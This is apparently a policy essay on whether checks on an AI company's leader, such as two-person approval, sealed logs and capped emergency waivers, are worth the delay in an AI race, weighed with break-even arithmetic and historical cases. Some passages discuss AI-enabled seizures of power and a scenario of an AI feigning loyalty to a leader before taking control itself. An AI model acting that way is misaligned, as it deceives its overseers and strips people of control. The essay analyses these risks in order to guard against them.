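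The approver should ask what evidence points to this engineer and whether the engineer has recently made a protected report. If the engineer has made one, someone the leader cannot dismiss, perhaps an outside lawyer, should decide whether to approve the search. The approver should also limit the search to signs of theft, which would exclude messages to directors or journalists unless there is separate evidence that they contain stolen research. If the suspect is a director, the notice should go to another director.

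A sealed log would contain private messages and details of the investigation, so a leak could hurt an innocent engineer or warn a guilty one. Requiring two people to open it makes a leak less likely. The company also needs a fixed date for opening it, say 90 days after the search begins, since a leader could otherwise keep the log sealed by never closing the case.

An honest leader would have their own reasons to want the log. If the engineer is guilty, the company may have to show a court or an employment tribunal how it found the evidence. If the engineer is innocent and the real spy is someone close to the chief executive, investigators may need the log to see who directed the search at the engineer.

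## Testing whether undivided command makes a company faster

A director can measure how long a check keeps people waiting for approval, but this doesn't show how long the same decision would take with one person in charge. Supporters of the race argument assume that an unchecked leader decides sooner and at least as well. If they are right, organisations under one person's command should usually be faster or more successful than others.

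### Fast and slow decisions in eight computer companies

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) is a small study of how quickly rival technology companies made big decisions. It covers eight microcomputer companies, each with 50 to 500 employees, in 1984 and 1985, when new technology and IBM's arrival were changing their market. Researchers interviewed the whole top team at each company, 53 people in all, and timed ten decisions from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act.

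The four fast companies took an average of 2.4 months per decision, while the four slow ones took 12. Fast teams considered more alternatives than slow ones and used more information, especially up-to-date figures on their own operations and competitors. They also took advice in two layers, relying most on experienced counsellors. Eisenhardt concluded that centralised decision making is not necessarily fast.

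An earlier paper from the same research project measured how much power each chief executive held. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, covered eight companies, six of which also appear in the study of speed. Combining the two gives this picture (the names are pseudonyms):

| Company | Months per decision | Power held by the chief executive |
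|---|---|---|
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | Not in the 1988 study |
| Forefront | 2 | Lower |
| Zap | 3 | Lower |
| Promise | 4 | Lower |
| Omicron | 6 and 12 | Lower |
| Neutron | 12 | Higher |
| Alpha | 12 | Higher |
| Presidential | 18 | Not in the 1988 study |

Alpha's chief executive decided alone whether to develop an IBM-compatible computer, and the decision still took a year. An Alpha vice-president described the company's rules as commandments, beginning with "Thou shalt not hire without presidential approval". The president also had to approve promotions and new markets. A leader who must approve everything can delay decisions just as a slow committee can.

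Eisenhardt and Bourgeois also found that executives under a powerful chief formed more alliances and lobbied more in private, while the chief controlled and withheld information. Companies with more of this behaviour performed worse.

Some of the evidence suggests that undivided command does make a company faster. Omicron had a less powerful chief executive and was slow, and its head of sales complained about "a frustrating amount of decorum" and the importance of consensus. At Triumph, the fastest company, a colleague said the chief executive "listens, makes up his mind, and does it", which is what many supporters of undivided command want.

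Six companies is also a very small sample. Even if power had nothing to do with speed, the two companies with powerful chief executives would both be among the three slow ones one time in five. Eisenhardt formed the conclusions from these six companies and did not test them on others. The study also looked at advice, which a chief executive can ignore, rather than a second person's power to veto a decision. It undermines the claim that deciding alone is always faster, but it doesn't show that a veto wouldn't slow a company down.

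### Powerful chief executives and founders with extra votes

Larger studies have compared companies' results rather than their speed. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) studied large American companies in the 1990s. It treated chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, held its top titles alone or were the only executive on the board. Companies with powerful chief executives did no worse on average, but more of them did very well or very badly.

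The explanation is that a group tends to average out its members' mistakes. Suppose four people each estimate what a data centre will cost, and each is typically wrong by 20%. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only 10%. One person deciding alone will typically be wrong by the full 20%, but can also act on a brilliant idea that the others would have weakened.

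Cause and effect could also run the other way, because founders may stay in charge longer in businesses that were already unpredictable. And share prices reflect what investors expect, not how fast a company works.

Research on dual-class shares, which give founders extra votes, tests the founder-control argument more directly. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, compared companies with such shares to similar companies without them. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly when they went public, but the advantage faded as the companies aged. Kim and Michaely, in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, found a similar decline, and also found that older dual-class companies became less innovative than their counterparts.

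A founder's judgement may matter most when the company is young and outsiders find its plans hard to assess. Founders with the best prospects may also be the ones who can demand extra votes, which would make control look more useful than it is. If the pattern holds in AI, the case for control is stronger at the newly listed Anthropic than at Meta, which went public in 2012. The pattern may soon matter for more companies, since a record 36% of new American listings in the first half of 2026 had dual-class shares (Whitehead and Nash, 2026, *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*).

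### Groves and the committee he answered to

Supporters of a single commander often point to General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, in September 1942. Within days he had secured a top priority rating for scarce materials, after threatening to tell President Roosevelt that the official responsible was obstructing the project. He later controlled the project's construction, security and much of its industrial work.

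Groves answered to a Military Policy Committee and did not have the last word on policy. The science administrator Vannevar Bush chaired the committee, and the army and the navy each had one member. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had suggested a larger committee, but Groves argued for three members, saying a bigger group would be slow. He also brought in outside experts to review the project's technical choices.

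One person controlled the project's daily work, but a small committee above him could meet quickly. The project is therefore poor evidence for freeing a leader from all oversight. In a company, a few directors who can vote by telephone could do the committee's job.

The Manhattan Project is a single success with an enormous wartime budget, and there was no second one under a larger committee to compare it with. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, so Leslie Groves, who directed the project, was not in the close race that his side feared. His strict secrecy also failed to stop Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

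### Democracies at war

If leaders who answer to nobody had a large advantage in speed and secrecy, dictatorships should do well in wars. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, examined wars between states since the early nineteenth century and found that democracies won most of those they fought and nearly all of those they started. They argue that this is mainly because elected leaders expect voters to punish a defeat and so avoid wars they are likely to lose, but also because soldiers from democracies show more initiative.

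Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, replied that wealth, population and allies explain victory in war far better than the type of government does, and disputed how Reiter and Stam had selected and classified wars. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, reanalysed the data. When he included draws and separated states that started a war from those that joined later, the democratic advantage became much less certain.

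The critics argue that democracy makes little difference to who wins, not that dictators win more often, but even this casts doubt on a large benefit from unchecked command. The comparison with companies is loose, because a voter can't refuse a general access to a weapon and a company's leader rarely faces anything like a national election. For a director, the most useful part of the theory is that leaders who will have to account for a failure may choose their projects more carefully.

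### AI companies ranked by who controls them

A more direct test is to compare the AI companies themselves. Meta and SpaceX are the two where one person has voting control. Musk's position at SpaceX is at least as secure as Zuckerberg's at Meta, because only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove him, and he holds about 91.6% of those shares, according to Whitehead and Nash.

The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies where no single person has voting control. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44. Artificial Analysis did not test Muse Wonder Full, Meta's stronger version, so the real gap may be smaller.

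This result is the opposite of what the race argument predicts, but it is weak evidence against the argument. If control had no effect, the two companies under one person's control would both miss the top three by chance one time in ten. The companies also differ in when they started, how much computing power they have, which researchers they hired and what they want from AI. Meta, for example, can profit from using AI in its advertising without having the best model. Any of these differences could explain a gap in test scores.

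Voting power is also a poor measure of who makes decisions. A founder with a majority of votes may leave research decisions to others, while a chief executive with few shares may get everything they ask for. A researcher comparing companies would need to know how long similar decisions took at each one and who could block them.

### Nvidia's eleven days without Jensen Huang

Nvidia is the dominant maker of AI chips, though it is not a frontier AI company. Jensen Huang, whom many people consider indispensable to Nvidia, co-founded it in 1993.

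On November 12, Nvidia announced the resignation, made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, and appointed Harvey Jones as its board's first chair. It expected operations, commitments to customers and product plans to continue "without interruption". Huang held under 4% of the votes, so unlike Zuckerberg or Musk, he could not have overruled the directors.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) reported that the company had lost about $800 billion in value that week. Five days after the announcement, Jones told investors that the board would not rehire Huang and had hired a search firm, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026). Kress defended the remaining managers, saying "We've got this". Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.84 billion, more than double the previous year's,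 and forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, above what analysts expected.

Nvidia's shares rose after the results but then fell again. By November 20 they were down more than 29% from the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Many technology founders, including Musk, were calling for Huang's return.

#### The government's part

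President Trump also came to support Huang's return. Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Trump said on November 16 he would not mind if Huang came back, and by November 20 wanted him to apologise and return. Huang's allies had told Trump that Huang was "too big to fail" and a victim of hostile officials, according to Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt (2026) in *Too big to fail*. On the evening of November 22, Trump phoned an Nvidia board meeting to argue for Huang.

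Officials did not all agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for an outside chief executive but softened his position that Sunday. Trump acted despite concerns in his own security agencies, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026), called the lobbying an unprecedented campaign by a president to bend a company's board to his will.

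The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on November 23, eleven days after announcing his resignation. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candour and that input from senior officials had convinced them he posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law.

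#### What each side can draw from it

Supporters of strong leaders can point to Nvidia's share price. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that it was up roughly 34% by midday, back to within about 5% of its level at the end of October. Investors had some reason to think that Huang mattered. Nvidia finances customers and supports many smaller AI companies, and some investors feared that these arrangements would weaken without him. Even Jeff Bezos, who allowed that Huang might not return, thought Nvidia was too complicated for an outsider to run.

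But the share price does not isolate Huang's effect on the business. EconoTimes reported in *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) that the shares were already falling before he left. The wider market can't explain the drop that followed, because the main indexes rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). When Huang returned, investors also learned that the search for a successor was over and that the president firmly supported the company, and either piece of news could have raised the price.

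Opponents can point to the forecast, which Nvidia issued while Kress was in charge. One analyst, Anshel Sag, expected no near-term effect from Huang's departure because the other managers were capable. The revenue figures are weaker evidence because Huang was still in charge during the quarter they cover. Eleven days is also far too short to judge whether a new generation of chips would have been late. Neither side can show that Nvidia moved faster or slower without him.

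Huang also returned under closer supervision. Jones stayed on as chair, and independent directors continued their investigation. A new board committee oversees export controls and national security, and Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to directors. Anyone who cites his return as proof that a company in a race needs its founder has to accept that he came back with more checks. The rise in the share price doesn't show that investors favored those checks, though, because Nvidia had announced most of them earlier.

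The episode weakens dismissal as a check on leaders. A board will struggle to dismiss a leader whom investors, staff or a president think is irreplaceable, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. Directors who expect that pressure should rely more on checks that work while the leader stays, such as second signatures and logs, and should prepare a successor before they need one.

A leader can also be indispensable to a company without helping his country win the race. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, wrote that "America must win the global AI competition" in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his testimony for a Senate hearing on December 3. But he had pushed for more chip exports to China, and Anthropic had warned the administration that Nvidia's chips power Chinese models. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged for the first time that advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What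 we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Jensen Huang denied giving Alice Huang any sensitive information and said he believed Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them to China.

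### When variable results are worth having

Defenders of undivided command make their best case when they accept that powerful leaders produce more failures. They can then argue that in a race where only the winner counts, finishing last is no worse than finishing second, so a company should want a leader who might do brilliantly, even if that leader is just as likely to do terribly.

Arithmetic supports this in a crowded race. Suppose five companies are each equally likely to finish at any time up to 90 days before or after the same date, so each has a 20% chance of winning. One of them then puts a bold leader in sole charge, which doubles its range to 180 days either side. It now has a 25% chance of finishing more than 90 days early, in which case it wins. It has a 50% chance of finishing within the same period as the others, where it wins one time in five. Otherwise it finishes more than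 90 days late and loses. Its overall chance of winning rises to 35%, although its average finish date is unchanged.

The company's chance of finishing last also rises to 35%. That isn't worth the risk if a company can still build a large business from second or third place. If all five companies do the same, each again has a 20% chance of winning.

With only two competitors, the benefit depends on which one is ahead. In the earlier example, a company's lead could differ from what it expects by up to 180 days. The next table shows what happens if that range doubles.

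| Expected lead over the rival | Chance of winning, range of 180 days either side | Chance of winning, range of 360 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days behind | 25% | 37.5% |
| Level | 50% | 50% |
| 90 days ahead | 75% | 62.5% |

Risky bets help a company that is behind, make no difference to one that is level, and hurt one that is ahead. The argument for unconstrained leaders therefore works better for Meta, which is trying to catch up with stronger models, than for Anthropic. It works badly for the United States against China. Trump says America is ahead, and if he is right, an official should prefer leaders with steady results.

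An official or an employee also has to consider what a failure would involve. An investor who owns shares in all five companies may not mind if one of them wastes a billion dollars on a bad design. People outside the company have more to lose if it gambles by skipping a security repair and thieves steal the model.

Even where variable results help, they have to come from the right kind of decision, such as a leader choosing an unfashionable research method or buying twice as many chips as a committee would. Checks on misuse don't restrict those choices, so wanting room for bold bets is no reason for a chief executive to refuse the checks.

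## Weighing speed against misuse as the stakes rise

Both sides of the race argument appeal to the stakes. A chief executive may say that the race is too important for the company to wait for a second person's approval, and a director may answer that the technology is too powerful for anyone to use without that approval. To choose between these arguments, the director has to compare how much misuse the approval requirement would prevent with how far it would set the company back in the race.

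### The break-even rule

A check is worth having if

fall in the chance of misuse × harm of misuse > fall in the chance of winning × value of winning

The value of winning is how much better things turn out if the company wins than if its rival does. The fall in the chance of winning is s × d, the cost of one day's delay multiplied by the days of delay the check causes. Nobody can put a reliable figure on the harm of misuse or the value of winning, but the director only needs the ratio between them:

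harm of misuse ÷ value of winning > (s × d) ÷ fall in the chance of misuse

In the main example, two companies are level and a two-person rule delays one of them by two days, which lowers its chance of being ahead by 0.56 percentage points. Suppose the rule also cuts the chance of serious misuse by the company's leader by one point, from 3% to 2%. The rule is then worth having if misuse would be more than 0.56 times as bad as losing the race, which is the break-even ratio. A director who thinks the two are equally bad should adopt it.

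If a committee takes 14 days over each urgent request instead, the company loses 168 days and about 47 points. Misuse would have to be 47 times as bad as losing the race to justify the delay. Even if the committee prevented all misuse, misuse would have to be about 16 times as bad. A director who cares about the race at all should reject this version and ask for a faster one.

Now suppose AI turns out to matter a thousand times more than anyone thought. Both harms grow a thousandfold, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the answer. High stakes alone therefore favour neither side. The probabilities and the length of the delay do affect the answer, as these invented cases show:

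| Situation | Fall in the chance of winning | Fall in the chance of misuse | Misuse must be more than this many times as bad as losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, 2 days' delay | 0.56 points | 1 point (3% to 2%) | 0.56 |
| Approver on call, 3 hours' delay | 0.03 points | 1 point | 0.03 |
| Committee, 168 days' delay | 47 points | 1 point | 47 |
| 2 days' delay, but misuse is very unlikely | 0.56 points | 0.1 points (0.3% to 0.2%) | 5.6 |
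| 2 days' delay in a closer race (30 days behind to 30 ahead) | 3.3 points | 1 point | 3.3 |
| The same closer race, with misuse more likely | 3.3 points | 5 points (10% to 5%) | 0.67 |

A chief executive can object to the two-person rule by arguing that misuse is very unlikely, and the fourth row shows that this is a serious objection. The director's best answer is usually to shorten the delay. With an approver on call, the rule in that row would be worth adopting even if misuse were only about a third as bad as losing the race.

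The comparison has to count delay and prevented misuse over the same period. The main example assumes that the race ends within a year. If it lasts three years, the rule causes six days of delay, and the director should compare that with the misuse the rule prevents over all three years.

### How the numbers change as AI improves

If more powerful AI made misuse more likely, or raised the harm of misuse by more than it raised the value of winning, checks would matter most when the stakes are highest. There is a good argument that it makes misuse more likely, because leaders will depend less on people who might refuse to help. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Tom Davidson describes a "phase shift" when AI can fully replace the people in a government or an army, rather than just help them with their work.

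A supporter of the race argument can reply that speed also matters more as the decisive moment approaches, if the companies are still level. People can predict the size of the lead more accurately by then, so the range of possible leads is narrower and each lost day is more likely to change who wins. In the table, narrowing the range raises the break-even ratio from 0.56 to 3.3, and a higher chance of misuse brings it back down to 0.67. Finding out which effect is larger at a real company takes evidence beyond the fact that the stakes are high.

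The size of the lead also affects how much harm a leader could do. In a separate interview, Davidson told 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, and a large lead in AI could let it dominate other countries. A leader whose company is level with a rival could do less harm, because the rival's AI could help people detect and resist an attempt to seize power.

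The case for checks is clearest when a company is well ahead, because a day's delay then matters little or not at all, and the company's leader has abilities that nobody else can match. The race argument applies better to a company that is level with its rival, although even there a fast check can pass the test.

### If the leader can remove the check

The main example assumes that the leader has to obey the two-person rule. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns, as Forethought does, that powerful people might remove safeguards. If, of every ten leaders the rule would have stopped, nine abolished it first, the rule would cut the chance of misuse by only 0.1 percentage points. Misuse would then have to be 5.6 times as bad as losing to justify the rule, ten times the ratio in the main example.

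A check that leaders can remove is a particularly bad tradeoff if only dishonest leaders remove it. It then causes its full delay under honest leaders, who keep it, and provides very little protection against misuse.

Forethought replies that many leaders would leave a check in place even if they could remove it. Davidson adds that the most likely wrongdoer starts without a plan to seize power and may accept a rule early on, when it looks like ordinary good practice and it is hard to justify exempting senior people. By the time the leader is tempted, removing the rule would attract attention. If half of leaders would leave it in place for that reason, the break-even ratio is 1.1.

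Directors can often fix the problem without slowing the approval of requests. They can require a board vote to change the rule and give staff or an outside trustee notice of any change. Both steps affect only how the company amends the rule. A leader can't cite the race as a reason to object unless the company has to abolish its own rules at short notice to compete.

### How likely a seizure of power is

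The 3% in the main example is invented, and the available estimates are guesses by people who study the problem. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years at about 10%. He put the chance of a coup at about 2% based on existing political trends without AI.

Davidson described how a few people could seize power within the next five years. AI might take over AI research within three years, a few people might control superintelligent AI a year later, and they might seize power within another year. When 80,000 Hours asked how likely this was, Davidson declined to give a percentage, saying that any number "would be made up", but he was not confident that the chance was below 1%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought it was a fair bit higher than 1%.

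In his 80,000 Hours interview, Holden Karnofsky guessed that a person taking over the world is less likely than AI taking over for its own ends, but "maybe not by that much". He didn't give a percentage for either.

Davidson's 10% covers presidents and generals as well as company leaders, so a director cannot use it directly in the rule. Suppose company leaders account for half of the eight points that AI adds, five companies share this risk equally, and all of it comes before the race ends. Each company's leader then has a 0.8% chance of seizing power. A check that removes a third of that risk lowers it by 0.27 points. If the check causes a two-day delay, it is worthwhile only if a seizure of power is at least about twice as bad as losing the race. With an approver on call, it is worthwhile if a seizure is at least about 0.13 times as bad.

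A director who shares Davidson's worry therefore still has a strong reason to make the check fast. The calculation also understates the benefit of the check because it includes only coups. A rule that stops a leader from taking over a country may also stop a leader from spying on directors, which is less harmful than a coup but much more likely.

Davidson himself thinks a coup probably won't happen. Power is widely distributed today, and almost everyone who has some would lose if one person took the rest, so they have a reason to insist on safeguards in time. This supports a low estimate only if they do insist. A director who rejects every check because a coup is unlikely would be relying on others to adopt them.

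### Whether misuse would be worse than losing

Many people want America to win the AI race so that an authoritarian government does not. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this case, and ranks a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome. It warns that powerful AI would let authoritarian rulers carry out repression without needing people to do it. Forethought's worry about company leaders has the same basis. Someone who wants America to win in order to prevent authoritarian rule should therefore count a seizure of power at home as a harm of the same kind as losing.

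Amodei has applied the worry to his own industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he ranked AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres, have the most expertise and could influence many millions of users. He thought their governance deserved "a lot of scrutiny". His ranking does not give a ratio directly, because it combines how likely the risks are with how bad they would be. But since he placed companies second, someone who follows his ranking might put the ratio somewhat below 1. The two-day rule would still be worthwhile at any ratio above 0.56.

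#### One ruler or many

A seizure of power by one person could be worse than rule by a large party. Davidson gives several reasons to prefer power in more hands:

- People who seize power are unusually likely to be ruthless or cruel, so they would probably rule worse than someone chosen at random.
- A group has to compromise, and its members tend to agree on fairer rules than each would choose alone.
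- People who want different things can often trade, so that each gets most of what matters to them.
- Competing ideas help a society to notice its moral mistakes.

Davidson thinks even ten rulers would be better than one. Wiblin observed that the Chinese Communist Party probably has a good deal of internal debate, at least compared with a country where one person decides everything. Davidson agreed, but warned that obedient AI could let a single leader rule without the rest of the party. The comparison therefore depends on how AI would change China's government as well as an American company.

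A company leader might also be a less harmful ruler. Davidson expects chief executives of AI companies to be more competent than heads of state, and competence can save lives in a pandemic or a war. He also hopes for rulers who let people with other views flourish, and an American founder may be more willing to do that than a party with a long record of censorship. But the check also has to work for the leader's successor, and for a leader changed by power, even if a director who knows the current leader finds these reasons persuasive.

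#### What losing would mean

Losing the race might not mean living under Chinese rule. One participant in the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* argues that people rarely get to choose whether America or China has very powerful AI. More often, they can affect whether China gets it 6 to 12 months after America or 3 to 6. Another participant wants a larger American lead mainly to give American developers time to work on safety.

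Anthropic also doubts that the race has a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest over values, rules and norms. A country that falls behind in such a contest can try to catch up, but people under a ruler with an obedient AI army and no need for workers may never get another chance. If that is right, misuse could be several times as bad as losing. But Anthropic also expects an advantage in computing power to compound, so a country that falls far behind may find it very hard to recover.

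The comparison is easier when the rival is another American company. Suppose the two companies are alike except that the rival's leader has no check. The winning company's leader has a 3% chance of misusing its system, or 2% with the two-person rule. If the companies are equally likely to win, adopting the rule at one of them lowers the overall chance of misuse by half a percentage point. The two-day delay makes the unchecked leader slightly more likely to win, but this removes only about 1% of that benefit. The company's investors would lose a little from the delay, while an official has almost no reason to object to the rule.

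### If AI takeover is the bigger danger

Some people would value winning much more because they fear that a careless rival would build AI that takes power for itself. By Dearnaley's figures, losing the race lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of a fifth of a good future's value. The ratio then depends on how much of that value a human seizure of power would destroy.

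| Share of a good future that a seizure would destroy | Times as bad as losing | Two-day rule (needs more than 0.56) | Approver on call (needs more than 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 | Worth having | Worth having |
| Half | 2.5 | Worth having | Worth having |
| A tenth | 0.5 | Just fails | Worth having |

People disagree about which row is right. Davidson says researchers have usually thought AI takeover would be worse, because AI might have completely alien values or kill everyone, whereas a selfish human ruler might still do some good with the leftover resources. He thinks the question is more complicated. Karnofsky guesses that human takeover would be just as bad or worse, since people are more likely than AI to be vindictive or to want others to suffer.

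When Forethought published its report in 2025, some readers drew a further conclusion from the bottom row, that work to prevent coups could do harm. They reasoned that if a human takeover destroyed only a tenth of the future's value and ended the race before AI could take over, it might be better than continuing the race, because losing 10% for certain is better than a greater than 10% chance of losing everything.

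The argument assumes that a human takeover would happen instead of an AI takeover, and there are good reasons to doubt this. A leader who tries to seize power with AI has to trust it with weapons and plans, and cannot ask other people to supervise it, because most of them would oppose the attempt. The prospect of personal rule would also make the race fiercer. Davidson describes how an AI with its own goals might pretend to be loyal to an ambitious leader, help that leader gain power and later take control itself. He compares this with the Spanish conquistadors, who helped local groups against their rivals before subduing them all.

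The objection matters more for some safeguards than for others. Putting all frontier AI development into a single government project might reduce the risk of AI takeover while making a coup easier. But audits for hidden loyalties, and security that stops people from tampering with a model, help prevent both. A two-person rule affects the risk of AI takeover mainly by causing delay, and the effect of that delay is already included in the value of winning.

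### Rome's answer to emergencies

A leader who accepts a check in normal times may still say it must be set aside in a crisis. This is reasonable, since an approver may be unreachable when the company has only an hour to act, but it also creates an opportunity for misuse. Davidson suggests that a president could use an emergency at home or tension abroad to push through a robot army that obeys the president personally.

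Writers on emergency government often start with the Roman dictatorship. In a crisis, the Senate normally asked a consul, one of the two annual heads of government, to name a dictator for a stated task, such as commanding an army or holding an election. The dictator could serve for six months at most, and custom required him to resign as soon as he had finished the task. Other officials stayed in their posts.

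The Romans separated the people who recognised the emergency from the person who gained power because of it. A chief executive who declares the race with China an emergency, and suspends the company's checks for as long as it lasts, fills both roles and has no fixed task or end date.

The Roman limits worked while other people had enough power to enforce them. Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, after his army captured Rome, and Julius Caesar took the office for life in 44 BC. An emergency rule could fail in the same way at a company whose leader controls the board, the staff's shares and the strongest models.

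Scholars warn against simple lessons from Rome. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, examines both the office's far-reaching powers and its legal limits. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood" and rejects the idea that a state switches from normal law to one person's unlimited will. Laws, institutions and less formal pressures still restrain power in an emergency. Similarly, a company can suspend one approval while keeping its logs, board and other rules in force.

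*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) compares the Roman approach to emergency powers with a more modern one. Some constitutions follow Rome and set out special powers in advance. Established democracies have more often passed ordinary laws that give the executive extra powers for a particular crisis. Legislators can then watch how the executive uses those powers, but such laws can outlast the crisis and become part of normal government. Ferejohn and Pasquino hold that emergency powers should restore the ordinary order, not permanently change it. By that standard, a leader could use a waiver to repel a hacker, but not to rewrite the model specification.

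### What studies of modern emergencies found

About nine in ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt (2016), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) studied natural disasters, which governments cannot stage as a pretext. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is evidence against the claim that a free hand helps leaders cope with a crisis.

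The result surprised them. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency.

The study doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths, because countries with weak public services may be more likely both to write strong powers into their constitutions and to handle disasters badly. It also found that presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones, which gives some support to a single executive. And an earthquake is a poor model of a race, in which a rival benefits from each hour of delay. Still, the findings count against the assumption that a leader with more freedom will handle a crisis better.

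*The Bound Executive*, a survey of more than a hundred countries during the 2020 pandemic, examined the related and common view that only the executive has the information, decisiveness and speed for a crisis, so ordinary checks effectively disappear. It found that courts, legislatures and regional governments kept restraining many executives, so checks can survive even an emergency that requires governments to act quickly.

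Bjørnskov, in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, reports that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when doing so is easier, although this did not hold for political turmoil. That suggests making a declaration difficult. But Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, and found that these were more common where a second legislative chamber had to approve. Leaders may ignore a procedure that is too demanding. A company is therefore likely to do better with one independent approver who answers quickly than with several committees that a leader in a hurry will bypass.

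### Writing an emergency waiver

An emergency waiver lets a company suspend a check in a crisis, on stated terms and for a stated time. The terms below are for the two-person rule, and their time limits are suggestions.

| Term | Weak version | Sounder version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an emergency | "A threat to our competitive position" | Listed events, such as an intruder in the company's network |
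| Who declares it | The leader | One of three independent directors on call, at the leader's request |
| When it lapses | When the leader decides that the crisis is over | After 72 hours, automatically |
| Who can renew it | The leader | Two independent directors the first time, the full board after that |
| What stays forbidden | Nothing | Switching off logs, training a model against its specification, dismissing reviewers, changing the waiver |
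| Who reviews it | The leader's own staff | Someone the leader cannot dismiss, within 30 days and with the full log |

The renewal rule borrows from Davidson's proposal that AI systems should need approval from a wider range of people before taking more extreme actions. A three-day waiver needs one director's approval. A two-week waiver weakens the check more, so it should need approval from more people.

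The company also has to decide what happens if no director answers. It could let the leader act alone after 30 minutes, for at most 12 hours, and log every attempt to reach a director. This would delay an honest leader by half an hour. A dishonest one could wait for a night when the directors were likely to be asleep, but the reviewer would see the timing and could ask why the request had to be made then.

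The list of forbidden actions should contain those that no honest response to a crisis requires. If hackers are inside the network, the security team may need a model without safeguards to trace them, but it does not need to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model or dismiss the person who reads the logs. Such actions could also do lasting damage within hours, and a review afterward might not be able to reverse it.

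A waiver can save a lot of time. In the earlier example where one urgent request waited 85 hours over a long weekend, the check delayed the company by four days in the year and lost it 1.1 points. If a waiver lets the company act on the weekend request at once, the delay falls to less than half a day and the loss to about 0.13 points.

The company gives up some protection in exchange. If half of the misuse the check would have stopped happens under the waiver, the check lowers the chance of misuse by only half a point. The break-even ratio still falls from 1.1 to about 0.25. In this example, even a waiver that lets through a good deal of misuse makes the check easier to justify. An approver on call would be better still, because the company would get the speed without losing protection.

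### How a waiver becomes permanent

The last calculation assumes that the waiver is rarely in force. A leader who plans to misuse a model can wait for the next emergency, so the check protects less as emergencies become more common.

A loose definition of what justifies suspending a check can make suspensions very common. Suppose four rivals each release an important model every 60 days, at unrelated times, and each release lets the leader suspend the check for 14 days. The check would be out of force about 65% of the time. Each suspension might look reasonable to the directors who approved it, since a rival had released a strong model. AI companies normally face competition, so directors should design the check itself to be fast enough for those conditions.

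Renewals can have the same effect. A three-day waiver lasts 30 days on average if directors approve nine out of ten renewal requests, and six days if they approve half. The work done under a waiver also creates pressure to renew it. A team that has spent three weeks using a model without second signatures will have planned its next month around that speed, and the people who used to approve requests will have taken on other duties. Restoring the check then looks like a new delay, and the leader can make the race argument against it again.

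American emergency law shows that a time limit achieves little if the person who benefits from the power can extend it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. Congress can pass a resolution ending an emergency, but the president can veto it.

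A company can guard against this by capping the total time under waiver, such as at ten days a year, whatever the reasons. Once the company has used those days, the leader would have to ask the board to amend the check itself, under the normal procedure and with notice to the staff. Directors would then have to decide openly whether they still want the check, using a year's record of how often the company suspended it and what the leader did each time.

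## Keeping a check when rivals have none

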